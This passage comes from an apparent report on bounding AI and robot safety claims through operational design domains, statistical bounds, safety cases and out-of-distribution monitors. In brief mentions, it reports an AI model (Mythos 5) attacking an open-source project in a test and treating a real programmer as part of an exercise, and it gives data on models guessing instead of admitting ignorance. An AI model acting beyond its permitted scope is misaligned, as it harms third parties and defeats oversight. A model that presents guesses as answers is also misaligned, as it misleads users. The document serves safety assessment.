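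The program finds conditions with plenty of records, whether or not those conditions are safe. If the robot had made hundreds of trips in heavy rain and slid off the kerb on many of them, the program would include heavy rain in the ODD unless someone had labelled those trips as outside it.

### Adding probabilities

An ordinary operational design domain (ODD) treats a cloudburst and a dry afternoon the same, regardless of how often each occurs. Wiesbrock, who objected that combinatorial tests ignore these frequencies, proposes assigning a probability to every combination of conditions, which in effect adds an operational profile to the ODD.

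If a program recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, a tester with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures will measure an accuracy of 94%, while a tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats in Germany at about three to four, and at that ratio the program's accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers worked correctly, but if a customer in Germany required 90%, the first would pass the program and the second would fail it.

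Nobody could write out a probability for every combination of 20 factors with five levels each. In Wiesbrock's method, the engineer enters only how often each level occurs, which takes 100 numbers, and describes the dependencies separately, for example that summer is warmer than winter. An algorithm works out the rest. Software can then draw test cases in realistic proportions, and the engineer can calculate how many to run. To measure a failure rate p to within ±d at 95% confidence takes roughly

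n = (1.96/d)² × p

tests. For a failure rate of about 1% and a margin of 0.2 percentage points, that is 9,600.

Using test cases in realistic proportions can also hide a problem. Wiesbrock imagines a rule that a train may miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. If light-skinned and dark-skinned people were equally common, a system that missed the first group once in ten billion cases and the second twice in 100 million would just about pass. The limit therefore has to apply to each group separately, and the same model of the ODD can supply test cases for each.

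Wiesbrock demonstrated the method by modelling the surroundings of an automatic train, including weather, curves and signals. This shows that an engineer can build such a model. Wiesbrock also reports earlier experiments in which even rough probabilities gave better results than combinatorial tests. The method's answers still depend on the numbers the engineer enters.

### Aircraft and medical devices

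Christensen and colleagues explain that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines an ODD much as the driving standards do, but applies it to any AI-based system and to each learned component inside one. An aircraft may be within its own limits while a neural network on board is outside the narrower limits of its training. The definition has to include how parameters relate to each other as well as the range of each, because a suitable landing speed, for example, depends on the weather.

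For a medical device, the main boundary is its intended use, which covers what the device is for, which patients it is for and who operates it. A car's operational design domain (ODD) does not restrict why a passenger is travelling. But a nurse who connects a pump meant for adults to a child has taken it outside its intended use, even if the ward, the temperature and the nurse are unchanged.

The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* advises designers to base these descriptions on how staff actually work, which may differ from official procedures. The descriptions should cover emergencies, maintenance and whatever else the staff are doing at the time. For example, an autonomous infusion pump still needs a nurse if the patient suddenly gets worse, but a designer who has read only the procedures may assume that the nurse is free to come.

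### General-purpose models and agents

Purpose matters even more for a general-purpose AI model, because users type requests for recipes and diagnoses into the same text box. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that such models have too many applications for anyone to assess their risks properly without an operational design domain (ODD). Aviation regulators likewise approve a particular design for particular requirements rather than approving vehicles in general.

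Khlaaf proposes that developers assess the risks of each intended application separately. Assessors would consider five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where a problem arises, protected characteristics such as age or race, and assets such as data and money. In one example, a program that classifies skin cancer, the application is health, the problem is in the training data, and the characteristic is race. If the training images include too few patients with non-white skin, the program may miss their cancers. Khlaaf rates the severity as "critical" and the frequency as "probable", each the second-highest grade.

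This is a good way to find hazards, but the categories work less well as boundaries. "Human health" has no precise limit like 3 mm of rain an hour, and it is unclear whether it includes advice about sleep. Khlaaf also leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of a hazard.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 testing practices to see what they can establish about AI agents that help commanders gather information and assign units. Richard, Frase and colleagues conclude that the evidence cannot support broad claims about such a system, but might support a claim about one role in a stated context, a combination they call a bounded mission envelope. They would adapt a method from driving, which is to declare a set of conditions and test the system in a sample of them. They note that engineers can list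 types of road and weather in advance, but that a battlefield is harder to describe and includes an enemy.

Richard and colleagues give an example of how a boundary can be too coarse. An agent proposes moving a maintenance unit to another area, and also proposes moving the unit that protects the main force, an hour before the main force attacks. Both proposals are the same type of action, reassigning one unit, so a tester who samples one action of each type may check only the harmless one. Richard and colleagues conclude that the envelope has to state which decisions the agent has authority to make.

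### Whether anyone can list the limits of open language

Nobody can list everything that people might ask a language model, but developers can list its uses, tools, permissions and user groups. They already do so for domain-specific agents, which *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) defines as agents with a fixed range of tasks and only the tools for those tasks. Limits on tools and access are also common in products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts 16 production systems in which users can restrict access to resources such as commands, files and the network. OpenAI's Codex, for example, starts with network access turned off. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) says that an ODD for agents should cover what they are allowed to do as well as what they can do. For example,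 a robot may be able to get through a crowded hospital corridor at an hour when the hospital forbids it.

Suppose the delivery company adds a customer-service agent and writes an envelope for it:

| Attribute | Limit | How software checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Customers logged in to an account | Login |
| Tools | Order database (read only) and refund form | Access rights |
| Refunds | Up to £20 per order | Payment system rejects larger amounts |
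| Length | Up to 30 messages | Counter |
| Use | Questions about the customer's own orders | A second model judges each request |

The first four limits are as exact as anything in the robot's ODD, and ordinary software can enforce them whatever the agent writes. The last is less exact. A customer may write, "My dinner never came and I'm diabetic, so what should I eat?" This is both an order question and a medical one, and the second model will misjudge some requests like it.

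Angell and colleagues found that a model can answer a request badly because of its wording, even when the request is clearly within the limits of safe operation. A list of uses helps testers choose which requests to sample, but they still have to measure how often the model answers badly.

The reply to the critics is therefore much stronger for an agent's actions than for its statements. In AISI's test in July 2026, a short list of permitted websites would probably have kept Mythos 5 away from the open-source project it attacked. But software has to enforce the list. Users of coding agents often write limits in a file of plain-language instructions, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that these work only if the model complies. Richard and colleagues describe checkers that test each action against a precise rule before it takes effect. Such a checker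 can apply "no refund above £20" but not "treat customers fairly", which is too vague.

### The domain that the model learned

People write ODDs in terms of things they notice, such as rain and road signs. A neural network works with arrays of numbers, and the conditions it handles well may have different boundaries. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, give the example of an image-recognition program that identified street art on a building as a bus. A painted wall would raise no concern in most ODDs, and dividing rain into finer bands would never reveal the problem. Conversely, fog that troubles a human driver may not affect the model as much.

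Ryan and McDermid worry that a detailed ODD will give engineers false confidence. They propose probing the trained model to find where it really works, then rewriting the ODD and adding safeguards for the gaps. Engineers would retrain the model only if a gap was serious and they had no better remedy, because retraining can move the boundaries again. Ryan and McDermid are unsure whether this is feasible, since someone has to translate the model's internal numbers into things on a street.

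Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing each class of conditions until the system fails about equally often throughout it, which requires no access to the model's internals. Wiesbrock admits that engineers can hardly do this systematically. But they can do it when failures cluster. If the robot keeps stopping on dry afternoons beside painted walls, the engineers can give painted walls a separate row.

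## Supporting a safety claim that holds only under stated conditions

Once the company has written down the conditions in which people may use its robot, it can state a maximum failure rate for those conditions. A bounded claim has this form: within envelope E and operational profile W, this version of the system has a failure rate of at most x, with confidence c.

Suppose the company has tested the robot through another winter and now has 10,000 trips without a failure: 9,000 in dry weather, 900 in rain and 100 in snow. By the 3/n bound, it can make this claim:

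| Part | The robot's claim | What would void it |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope E | Mapped pavements in one district; dry weather, rain up to 3 mm an hour or light snow | A trip in heavy rain or in another district |
| Profile W | 90% dry, 9% rain, 1% snow | A winter with much more snow |
| Failure rate x | At most 0.0003 per trip | Failures that nobody recorded |
| Confidence c | 95% | Trips that were near copies of each other |
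| Version | Software 4.1 with the present camera | An update or a new camera |

The claim doesn't cover a trip in heavy rain, but it still holds for the other trips. A change in the profile is harder to notice because it can make the number wrong even when every trip stays inside the envelope.

The company has to define "failure" before it starts counting failures. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor in a self-driving car that either allows the car's next move or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous move. If the log doesn't record which kind each failure was, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. It can also be hard to tell whether an event was a failure. If the car brakes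 and nobody is hurt, engineers have to work out what would have happened if it hadn't braked.

The confidence level depends on the trips being independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compares the usual calculation with a conservative one for an assessor who has doubts about independence. At first the two give almost the same confidence. As more tests pass without a failure, confidence under the usual calculation approaches certainty, while under the conservative one it peaks and then falls towards zero. The fall makes sense because engineers would also get a very long clean record if each test merely repeated the one before.

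Stating the version is harder for AI agents that keep a memory. Richard and colleagues point out that such an agent may change from one week to the next without being updated. They recommend stating the conditions under which the evidence expires and making someone responsible for those conditions. Salako and Muhammad cite research on reusing evidence from before an update, but it rests on the assumption that the update was an improvement, which the company would need grounds to believe.

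### When actual use differs from the tests

The bound of 0.0003 assumes that customers use the robot in the same proportions of dry weather, rain and snow as the testers did. Suppose actual use is 60% dry, 10% rain and 30% snow.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, solved this problem for systems that shut down nuclear reactors, which have to respond to several kinds of incident. At 95% confidence, their bound is

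3 × the largest value of (share of use / number of trials),

provided that none of the trials failed.

| Condition | Trials | Share of use | Share of use / trials | Times 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 9,000 | 60% | 0.000067 | 0.0002 |
| Rain | 900 | 10% | 0.00011 | 0.00033 |
| Snow | 100 | 30% | 0.003 | 0.009 |

The new bound is 0.009, or nine failures per 1,000 trips. It is thirty times the old one, although the robot is the same and has never failed.

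We use only the largest value because it gives the worst case consistent with the tests. A test record with no failures rules out any set of failure rates that would have produced more than about three failures on average. The worst case puts those three expected failures wherever they would raise the overall failure rate in use the most. Putting all three in snow implies a failure rate of 3% there (three in 100 trips), which contributes 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.009 to the overall rate. Putting all three in dry weather implies a rate of one in 3,000, which contributes only 0.0002. Any mixture gives a lower overall rate than putting all three in snow.

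In other words, the 10,000 trips count as only 333 under the new profile. Those 333 are all 100 snow trips, 200 of the dry trips and 33 of the rain trips.

To bring the bound back to 0.0003, the company must add 2,900 clean trips in snow, for a total of 3,000, and 100 in rain, for a total of 1,000. The remedy takes far fewer extra tests for conditions that are expected to stay rare. In one of Bishop and Povyakalo's examples, a class of incident accounts for six of 3,000 tests. If that class makes up 10.2% of actual use instead of 0.2%, the bound rises from 0.001 to about 0.04. With 300 extra tests of that class, it would have risen only to about 0.002.

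Simply reweighting the observed results would not have worked for the robot. Its observed failure rate is zero in all three conditions, so any weighted average is also zero, even though the tests leave more uncertainty about the failure rate in some conditions than in others. Wiesbrock recommends reweighting for the program that tells cats from dogs, where both testers had plenty of errors to count.

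The robot might fail every time in a condition with no trials, so that condition can add its whole share of use to the upper bound on the failure rate. Without the 100 snow trips, the bound for a winter with 30% snow would be just over 0.3. In the robot's first January, 22% of trips took place in conditions without adequate evidence, so tests alone could not have supported a bound below 22% for the whole month. The company would do better to exclude those conditions and make a useful claim about the other 78% of trips.

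The calculation also doesn't test whether the conditions were divided into the right classes. If all 100 snow trips were in dry powder, slush is a separate, untested condition, and somebody has to notice this.

### What coverage figures leave out

Coverage is the fraction of conditions that the tests have exercised, out of a list that somebody wrote.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually open example. SMIRK is a system that brakes for pedestrians, built to run in a simulator, and the researchers published the program together with its safety case. They listed six factors, including the pedestrian's appearance, distance and direction, which make 2,430 combinations. They chose 25 scenarios, covering about 1% of the combinations.

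The 25 scenarios can't cover every pair of values, although Borg and colleagues say they do. Six appearances and five directions already make 30 pairs, and each scenario contains only one of them. Only one of the 25 scenarios has a pedestrian walking straight towards the car. Readers can catch the mistake because Borg and colleagues printed both the list and the scenarios. They couldn't check the claim if a company reported only "100% pairwise coverage".

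Even full coverage would not test the conditions that the list omits. SMIRK's list has no night, no rain and no second pedestrian, and Borg and colleagues said they left these out on purpose. Unnoticed omissions are worse. If the delivery companies in Chicago had tested every entry on a list without glass bus shelters, they could have reported full coverage before the first crash.

Other measures are based on the system's internals. For ordinary software, testers measure the share of code statements that the tests have run. A rough equivalent for neural networks is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests have activated. Wiesbrock considers such measures useful for finding systematic errors, but not proof that the system works in its intended setting. A person in a wheelchair might activate the same neurons as a person on foot, and the network could still wrongly predict where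 the wheelchair user is going.

Coverage does not measure how well the system performed either. In the developers' own tests, SMIRK's network found 99.86% of pedestrians but only 78% of those who were partly hidden. Only 778 of the 139,526 pictures in the test set showed partly hidden pedestrians, but these accounted for 169 of the 191 misses. If one pedestrian in ten were partly hidden in actual use, the network would miss about 2.2% of all pedestrians instead of 0.14%.

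### From test results to a safety case

A safety case has to include an argument for why evidence such as a bound or a coverage figure supports the claim, and the assumptions that argument depends on.

In a small safety case for the robot, the claim might be that on dry pavements it fails to stop for a pedestrian on at most one trip in 3,000. The evidence is 9,000 dry trips without a failure. The argument is that these trips were a fair sample of dry-weather use, so the 3/n bound applies. The assumptions are that staff cleaned the camera on schedule and that the log recorded every failure. Each of these can be wrong while the others are right, so they are worth writing down separately.

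The University of York's method for systems that learn from data is called AMLAS. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Decide which safety requirements the learned component has to meet, and in what environment.
2. Turn them into requirements that engineers can measure.
3. Collect data, and justify why it is relevant, complete, balanced and accurate.
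4. Train the model and test it during development.
5. Verify it with data that played no part in its development.
6. Install it in the whole system and test that.

Each stage ends with a written argument, and the top claim is that the component meets its requirements in the defined environment. SMIRK's developers followed this method, starting from the requirement to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. One measurable requirement they derived from this was to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. The network missed 0.28% in their own tests. The complete safety case contains 34 documents and other items, and it covers one component on a simulated country road with no other traffic.

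Hawkins and colleagues also require developers to record the assumptions behind the case and check them during use. In their example, engineers train and test a pedestrian detector in good light. Its results may no longer meet the requirements at dusk, so the car monitors the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, applies the same idea to the whole product. According to the National Academies, it requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim, including claims about design decisions and testing procedures. It also has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim holds in use. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a car that is supposed to keep one metre away from pedestrians. If it often comes closer,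 something in the car or its safety case is wrong, and the company can find this out before the car hits anyone.

### Searching for defeaters

A defeater is a reason why the argument might be wrong even though the evidence is genuine. In the robot's case, pedestrians may have jumped out of its way, which would not appear in the log, or the test routes may not have included the street outside the school.

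Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a safety case should be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the verdict. Reviewers should test this by looking for such information, which they call defeaters. They also want the evidence to establish that faults of a certain type are absent, not just that the developers did penetration testing to some standard. If doubts remain, the developers must record them and show that these doubts pose negligible risk.

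Koopman objects that no one can build an argument without gaps for a self-driving car, because the world is too open to predict. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that developers can still include the poorly understood parts as explicit steps, and then monitor them or accept them as known risks. This seems right, but it only helps with doubts that somebody has thought of. Developers can include a doubt about how the robot behaves in slush, but they can't include glass bus shelters until someone thinks of them, and it is hard to promise "no credible new information" about a city street.

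SMIRK's published safety case contains a defeater. One requirement is that the detector perform as specified in all situations within the operational design domain, but the network missed 22% of partly hidden pedestrians. It still met the overall 7% limit because so few pedestrians were partly hidden. Borg and colleagues mention these pedestrians as an exception, but still treat the results as support for their robustness requirements. A sceptical reviewer would ask how common such pedestrians are on real country roads.

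For AI agents, Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weakest part of the safety case. A developer may have a clear claim and sound test results but no good reason to think that the agent will behave in the field as it did in the test. NASA's engineers had this problem when they applied the Crater formula to debris far larger than any in its tests. Writing down that inference would not have made it valid, but a reviewer could then have challenged it.

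### Understanding the system or measuring it

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can make a strong case that a learned component is safe. Engineers trust aircraft software more than testing alone could ever justify because they also understand its design and can explain why it works. Nobody understands a large neural network this way, so Bloomfield and Rushby want the safety claim to rest on something simpler that guards the network.

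A clear example is an unmanned aircraft that an AI flies within a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system tracks the aircraft's position and takes over if it is about to leave. The claim that the aircraft stays inside then depends on the navigation system, which engineers can analyse in full, and hardly at all on the AI. It also depends much less on the operational profile, because the navigation system works the same way however unusual the AI's inputs are.

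Understanding the guard also reduces the testing needed. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers have good grounds for 95% confidence that the software has no faults, n hours without a failure make another 10n likely. Without that confidence, they give only even odds of another n. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using this to extend a claim in steps. If an aircraft system needs to run 100,000 hours without a failure in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing would be enough, and the first year's experience would then support the claim for the second. Koopman accepts this only where the initial confidence is justified, and he points out that the earliest users bear more risk.

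Guards work less well when they have to detect the danger themselves. A satellite receiver can locate an aircraft, but a car's guard has to find pedestrians, which usually requires another neural network. Simple emergency braking is easier to analyse but misses many hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which such systems had some success with rear-end collisions but none with sideways collisions at junctions.

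A guard that relies on the main system's perception of its surroundings will repeat that system's errors. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It never correctly predicted her path, so a guard that relied on its output would have had no correct path to check.

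Two separate perception systems would help, but it is hard to say how much. Some cases are hard for both systems, as happens with programs written by separate teams, and Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to show that the systems fail independently. They propose using varied learned systems to keep the car out of dangerous situations most of the time, with a simple, well-understood backup for last-second emergencies.

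*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) relies much more on measurement. It divides a safety target for the whole system into targets for its components. It then estimates a classifier's reliability from the operational profile and from evidence about its robustness, meaning how well its answers hold up when the inputs change slightly. Bloomfield and Rushby think this meets many of their conditions, but they object that much of the evidence comes from a statistical model. They would prefer checks that run while the system is in use.

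The choice depends mostly on how low the failure rate has to be and whether a simple device can detect the danger. For the delivery robot, a low top speed and a bumper that cuts the motor can provide most of the support for the claim about injuries. For the company's customer-service agent, the payment system's £20 limit provides most of the support for the claim about refunds. No simple device can check whether the agent's advice to a diabetic customer is sound, so the company has to measure how often the advice is wrong and state the conditions under which it was measured. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes is good evidence that a system with learned components can perform very well, but most of that evidence was collected after release.

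The National Academies' 2025 assessment was closer to Bloomfield and Rushby's. It found that machine-learning components do not yet meet the standards for safety-critical systems, because their statistical methods underweight rare events. Training usually minimises the average error, which can be low even if a model does badly in rare conditions. The National Academies want developers to divide the operating domain into scenarios and verify accuracy in each, with stricter limits where mistakes would do more harm.

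If the engineers established the bound separately for each condition, the claim would no longer depend on the operational profile. A failure rate of at most 0.0003 in every condition is also at most 0.0003 in any mixture of them. But the robot would then need 10,000 trips without a failure in each of dry weather, rain and snow, or 30,000 in all, and the number grows with every condition the engineers separate.

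More trips alone would not be enough, because a system in an open world also has to notice when it has left its domain or encountered something new. Developers can test this ability only on unfamiliar objects they have already collected. The National Academies conclude that nobody can check before release whether those objects resemble the ones the system will encounter.

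## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and switching to a fallback

To stay inside its validated envelope, a system has to observe the current conditions, decide whether they lie inside the envelope, and switch to a fallback if they don't. A fallback is what a system does when it can no longer operate normally. Suppose the delivery robot's sensors detect snow on 95% of snowy trips, its software decides to stop on 90% of those, and the robot reaches a safe spot on 98% of the trips where it decides to stop. It will handle snow properly on 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 84% of snowy trips, although each step looks reliable by itself.

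Engineers use two kinds of monitor to decide when a system should switch to a fallback. One compares measurements with declared limits, such as 3 mm of rain an hour. The other checks whether an input resembles the system's training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection. The robot needs both because each can miss conditions that the other detects. Rain of 4 mm an hour exceeds a declared limit, but the camera's pictures may look the same as at 3 mm. The robot's neural network may never have processed anything like a painted wall, which breaks no declared limit.

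### Checking declared limits

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) designed a monitor for automated valet parking, in which the car finds a space by itself after the driver gets out. They traced the ways the car could hit a pedestrian back to conditions the car can measure, and divided each condition into bands. For example, the worst of the five fog bands is visibility below 60 metres. While the car is moving, the monitor combines live measurements with the uncertainty of the obstacle-detection program to estimate how likely that program is to work correctly, with a margin of error. A car could slow down as this estimate falls, before any single condition reaches its limit.

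They also used software to refine the limits using simulated drives, and some of the resulting rules contradict each other. One rule excludes speeds above about 44 km/h in certain light, while another allows speeds above about 57 km/h in the same light if the rain stays below a certain level. A monitor can't apply both, so someone has to check rules like these before a car relies on them.

Even a clear limit needs care. The robot's rain limit is an average over one minute. If a downpour of 12 mm an hour starts suddenly, the average takes 15 seconds to reach 3 mm an hour, and by then the robot may have driven 25 metres. If the rain hovers around 3 mm an hour, the robot will keep stopping and starting unless the engineers set a lower limit for starting again, such as 2 mm an hour. The measurements can also be wrong. Hodge and colleagues mention a software module that works in Celsius while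 the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. On a mild day of 20 degrees Celsius, the system would read the temperature as 20 degrees Fahrenheit, which is well below freezing, and the robot would not go out.

### Comparing an input with the training data

A neural network for recognising objects turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features, before it decides what the picture shows. Pictures that the network treats as similar have similar features. Sun and colleagues (2022) used this to measure how unfamiliar a picture is. Their score for a new picture x is

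s(x) = the distance from the features of x to the kth nearest features in the training data.

If k is 10, the score is the distance to the tenth most similar training picture. Using the tenth instead of the first keeps one odd training picture from making all new pictures near it look familiar.

The engineers then score 1,000 ordinary pictures that were not used in training and choose a threshold that 950 of them stay below, say 0.40. The monitor will raise a false alarm on about 5% of ordinary pictures. It will flag a snowy street that scores 0.72. But because the monitor relies on the network's own features, it can share the network's mistakes. If a painted wall scores 0.31 because the network represents it much like a bus, the monitor lets it through, and the network may mistake it for a bus.

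The engineers set the threshold using only familiar pictures, which is convenient but fixes only the rate of false alarms. To find out how many unfamiliar pictures the monitor misses, they have to collect some and test the monitor on them.

### False alarms when unfamiliar conditions are rare

As an invented example, suppose that the monitor classifies each trip once, flagging 90% of trips in unfamiliar conditions and falsely flagging 5% of ordinary trips. In a mild month, only ten trips in 10,000 involve anything unfamiliar. The engineers could raise the threshold, which would reduce false alarms to 0.5% of ordinary trips but also reduce detection to 60% of unfamiliar ones.

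| | Unfamiliar trips in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild month, low threshold | 10 | 9 | 1 | 500 | 1.8% |
| Mild month, high threshold | 10 | 6 | 4 | 50 | 11% |
| Snowy January, low threshold | 1,200 | 1,080 | 120 | 440 | 71% |

With the low threshold, staff in a mild month would answer about 56 false alarms for every real one, and they might well stop paying attention. The high threshold produces a tenth as many false alarms, but the robot misses four times as many unfamiliar trips. The best choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. 500 false alarms may be tolerable if each one only slows the robot for a few seconds, but they are not if each one leaves a robot standing on a pavement until someone fetches it.

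False alarms add up quickly with a camera because it takes many pictures per trip. At ten pictures a second, a false-alarm rate of 5% per picture would mean a false alarm every two seconds on average. Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the robot reacts, which filters out isolated false alarms but delays the response to conditions that really are unfamiliar.

### Measured performance and a theoretical limit

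Jingyang Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared detectors in a benchmark called OpenOOD v1.5. In one part, they used a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday pictures in 1,000 categories. They measured each detector's AUC, which here is the chance that an unfamiliar picture scores higher than a familiar one. Guessing would give 50%.

The nearest-neighbour method achieved about 90% on pictures very different from the training data, such as close-ups of textures, but only about 71% on new categories that resembled the old ones. A much simpler method, which treats a picture as unfamiliar if the network has low confidence in its answer, did worse on the first kind (about 85%) but better on the second (about 76%). Both methods were worse at detecting unfamiliar things that resemble familiar ones, which are also the most likely to get a confident wrong answer.

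Better detectors can improve these figures, but no detector can work well for every unfamiliar condition. Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath (2021) proved that no method can guarantee results better than chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar inputs matter. Any useful detector has to let most familiar inputs through. If a new condition produces only the inputs that the detector lets through most readily, the detector will flag them even less often than it flags familiar inputs. Someone could build a different detector for that condition, but the same argument would apply to it. Fang and colleagues (2022) proved related impossibility results in learning theory, and also found conditions under which a detector can be learned.

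Black ice is close to this worst case. If it looks exactly like wet concrete to the robot's camera, no detector that uses only the pictures can tell them apart. A thermometer can, so a monitor that checks declared limits sometimes catches what an image-based detector misses. Engineers can also collect pictures of snow, leaves and glass shelters and choose a detector that works well on those, but the performance they measure will apply only to those conditions.

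Hodge and colleagues point out that a network may fail to learn something even though its training data covered it. Neither monitor is designed to catch this kind of failure. If the robot's network never properly learned to recognise prams, the robot may not stop for one, even if the pram is inside the declared limits and close to several training pictures.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches a guaranteed margin to a program's predictions without knowing how the program works. Say the robot predicts its stopping distance. The engineers record 99 stops that they didn't use to build the predictor, calculate how much each actual distance exceeded the predicted one, and sort these errors from smallest to largest. The 95th error is 12 cm. If the robot now predicts 40 cm, it plans for 52 cm, and there is at least a 95% chance that it stops within that distance.

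This works for the same reason as the Good-Turing estimate. If the next stop comes from the same mixture of conditions as the 99 recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, and so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th. In general, with n recorded errors and a permitted failure rate α, the engineers use the error at position

(n + 1) × (1 − α),

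rounded up. For a program that names objects, the same method gives a set of possible answers in place of a margin. A set such as "bus, wall, lorry" is a useful sign that the program is unsure, and the robot could slow down whenever the set contains more than one answer.

The guarantee is an average over all conditions. A margin that holds on 97% of dry trips and 77% of rainy ones still holds on 95% of trips overall if one trip in ten is rainy. The engineers can avoid this by calculating a separate margin for each condition, if they have enough records of each.

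Distribution shift is a more serious problem. Suppose frost makes every error three times as large. A margin of 12 cm then covers only the stops whose error would have been at most 4 cm in ordinary weather. If 60 of the 99 recorded errors were that small, the real coverage on frost is about 60%, while the robot's software still reports 95%. Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) showed how to restore the guarantee by giving more weight to records from conditions that have become more common. But this requires knowing how much more common they are, and it can't help with frost if no stops were recorded in frost. Barber and colleagues (2023) showed that a small shift can cause only a small loss of coverage, but engineers can rely on this only if they have some way of knowing that the shift is small. A conformal margin is therefore useful inside the envelope, but the robot still needs a monitor to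 detect when it has left the envelope.

### Whether a language model signals that it does not know

A language model could do part of the monitoring itself by telling the user when it doesn't know an answer. Models differ a great deal in how often they do this. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It includes a measure called the hallucination rate:

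incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

When a model can't answer a question correctly, it can admit that it doesn't know instead of giving a wrong answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly in November 2026. It was running at maximum effort, the setting that lets it reason longest before answering. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives a rate of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort in October, and rates of 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort.

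A rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong, because it leaves out the questions the model got right. The published scores imply roughly these results per 100 questions:

| Model and effort | Correct | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
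| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Opus 5.5 gives the most correct answers of the three, but it also gives more than three times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. Which one is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% when a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, and 90% when it loses nine times as much, as it might for a question about medicine. Most tests count only correct answers, so c is zero and guessing can only raise a model's score. Kalai and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, argue that this is one reason language models guess.

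The rates also depend on the version and the settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more often than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which had a rate of 50% in October. OpenAI's rate had previously fallen. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September, using an older set of questions. A company that relies on a model to admit ignorance therefore has to measure the rate again after every update, at the effort setting its customers will use. Overall, models have improved a good deal. When Artificial Analysis (2025) published the first version of the test in November 2025, even the best models gave only slightly more correct answers than wrong ones.

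A developer can also estimate a model's uncertainty from its answers. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) sampled several answers to the same question and measured how much they differed in meaning. If a model names four different cities in five attempts, it is probably guessing. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, this measure distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.79. The models tested are old now, but even with newer models, the method can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

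Both approaches concern facts. An agent that readily admits it doesn't know a date may still fail to notice that a task has taken it outside its permitted use. Claude Mythos 5 failed to notice this when it treated a real programmer as part of an exercise.

### What to do after an alarm

The simplest fallback is to stop, which for a language model means refusing the request. A system can also carry on with reduced abilities. A robot might drive at walking pace, and an AI customer-service agent might keep answering questions but lose access to the refund form. Or the system can hand over to a person.

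Handing control to a person takes time. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automated cars and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average. They took longer if they were holding a phone or another device, and less time if the situation was urgent. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph, with no emergency and no time limit, and found that they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At that speed, a car travels about 85 metres in 2.7 seconds and about 800 metres in 25.7.

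Drivers also need time after taking hold of the wheel before they can steer steadily. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. The average time is a poor basis for a design, because the system has to work for the slowest drivers too.

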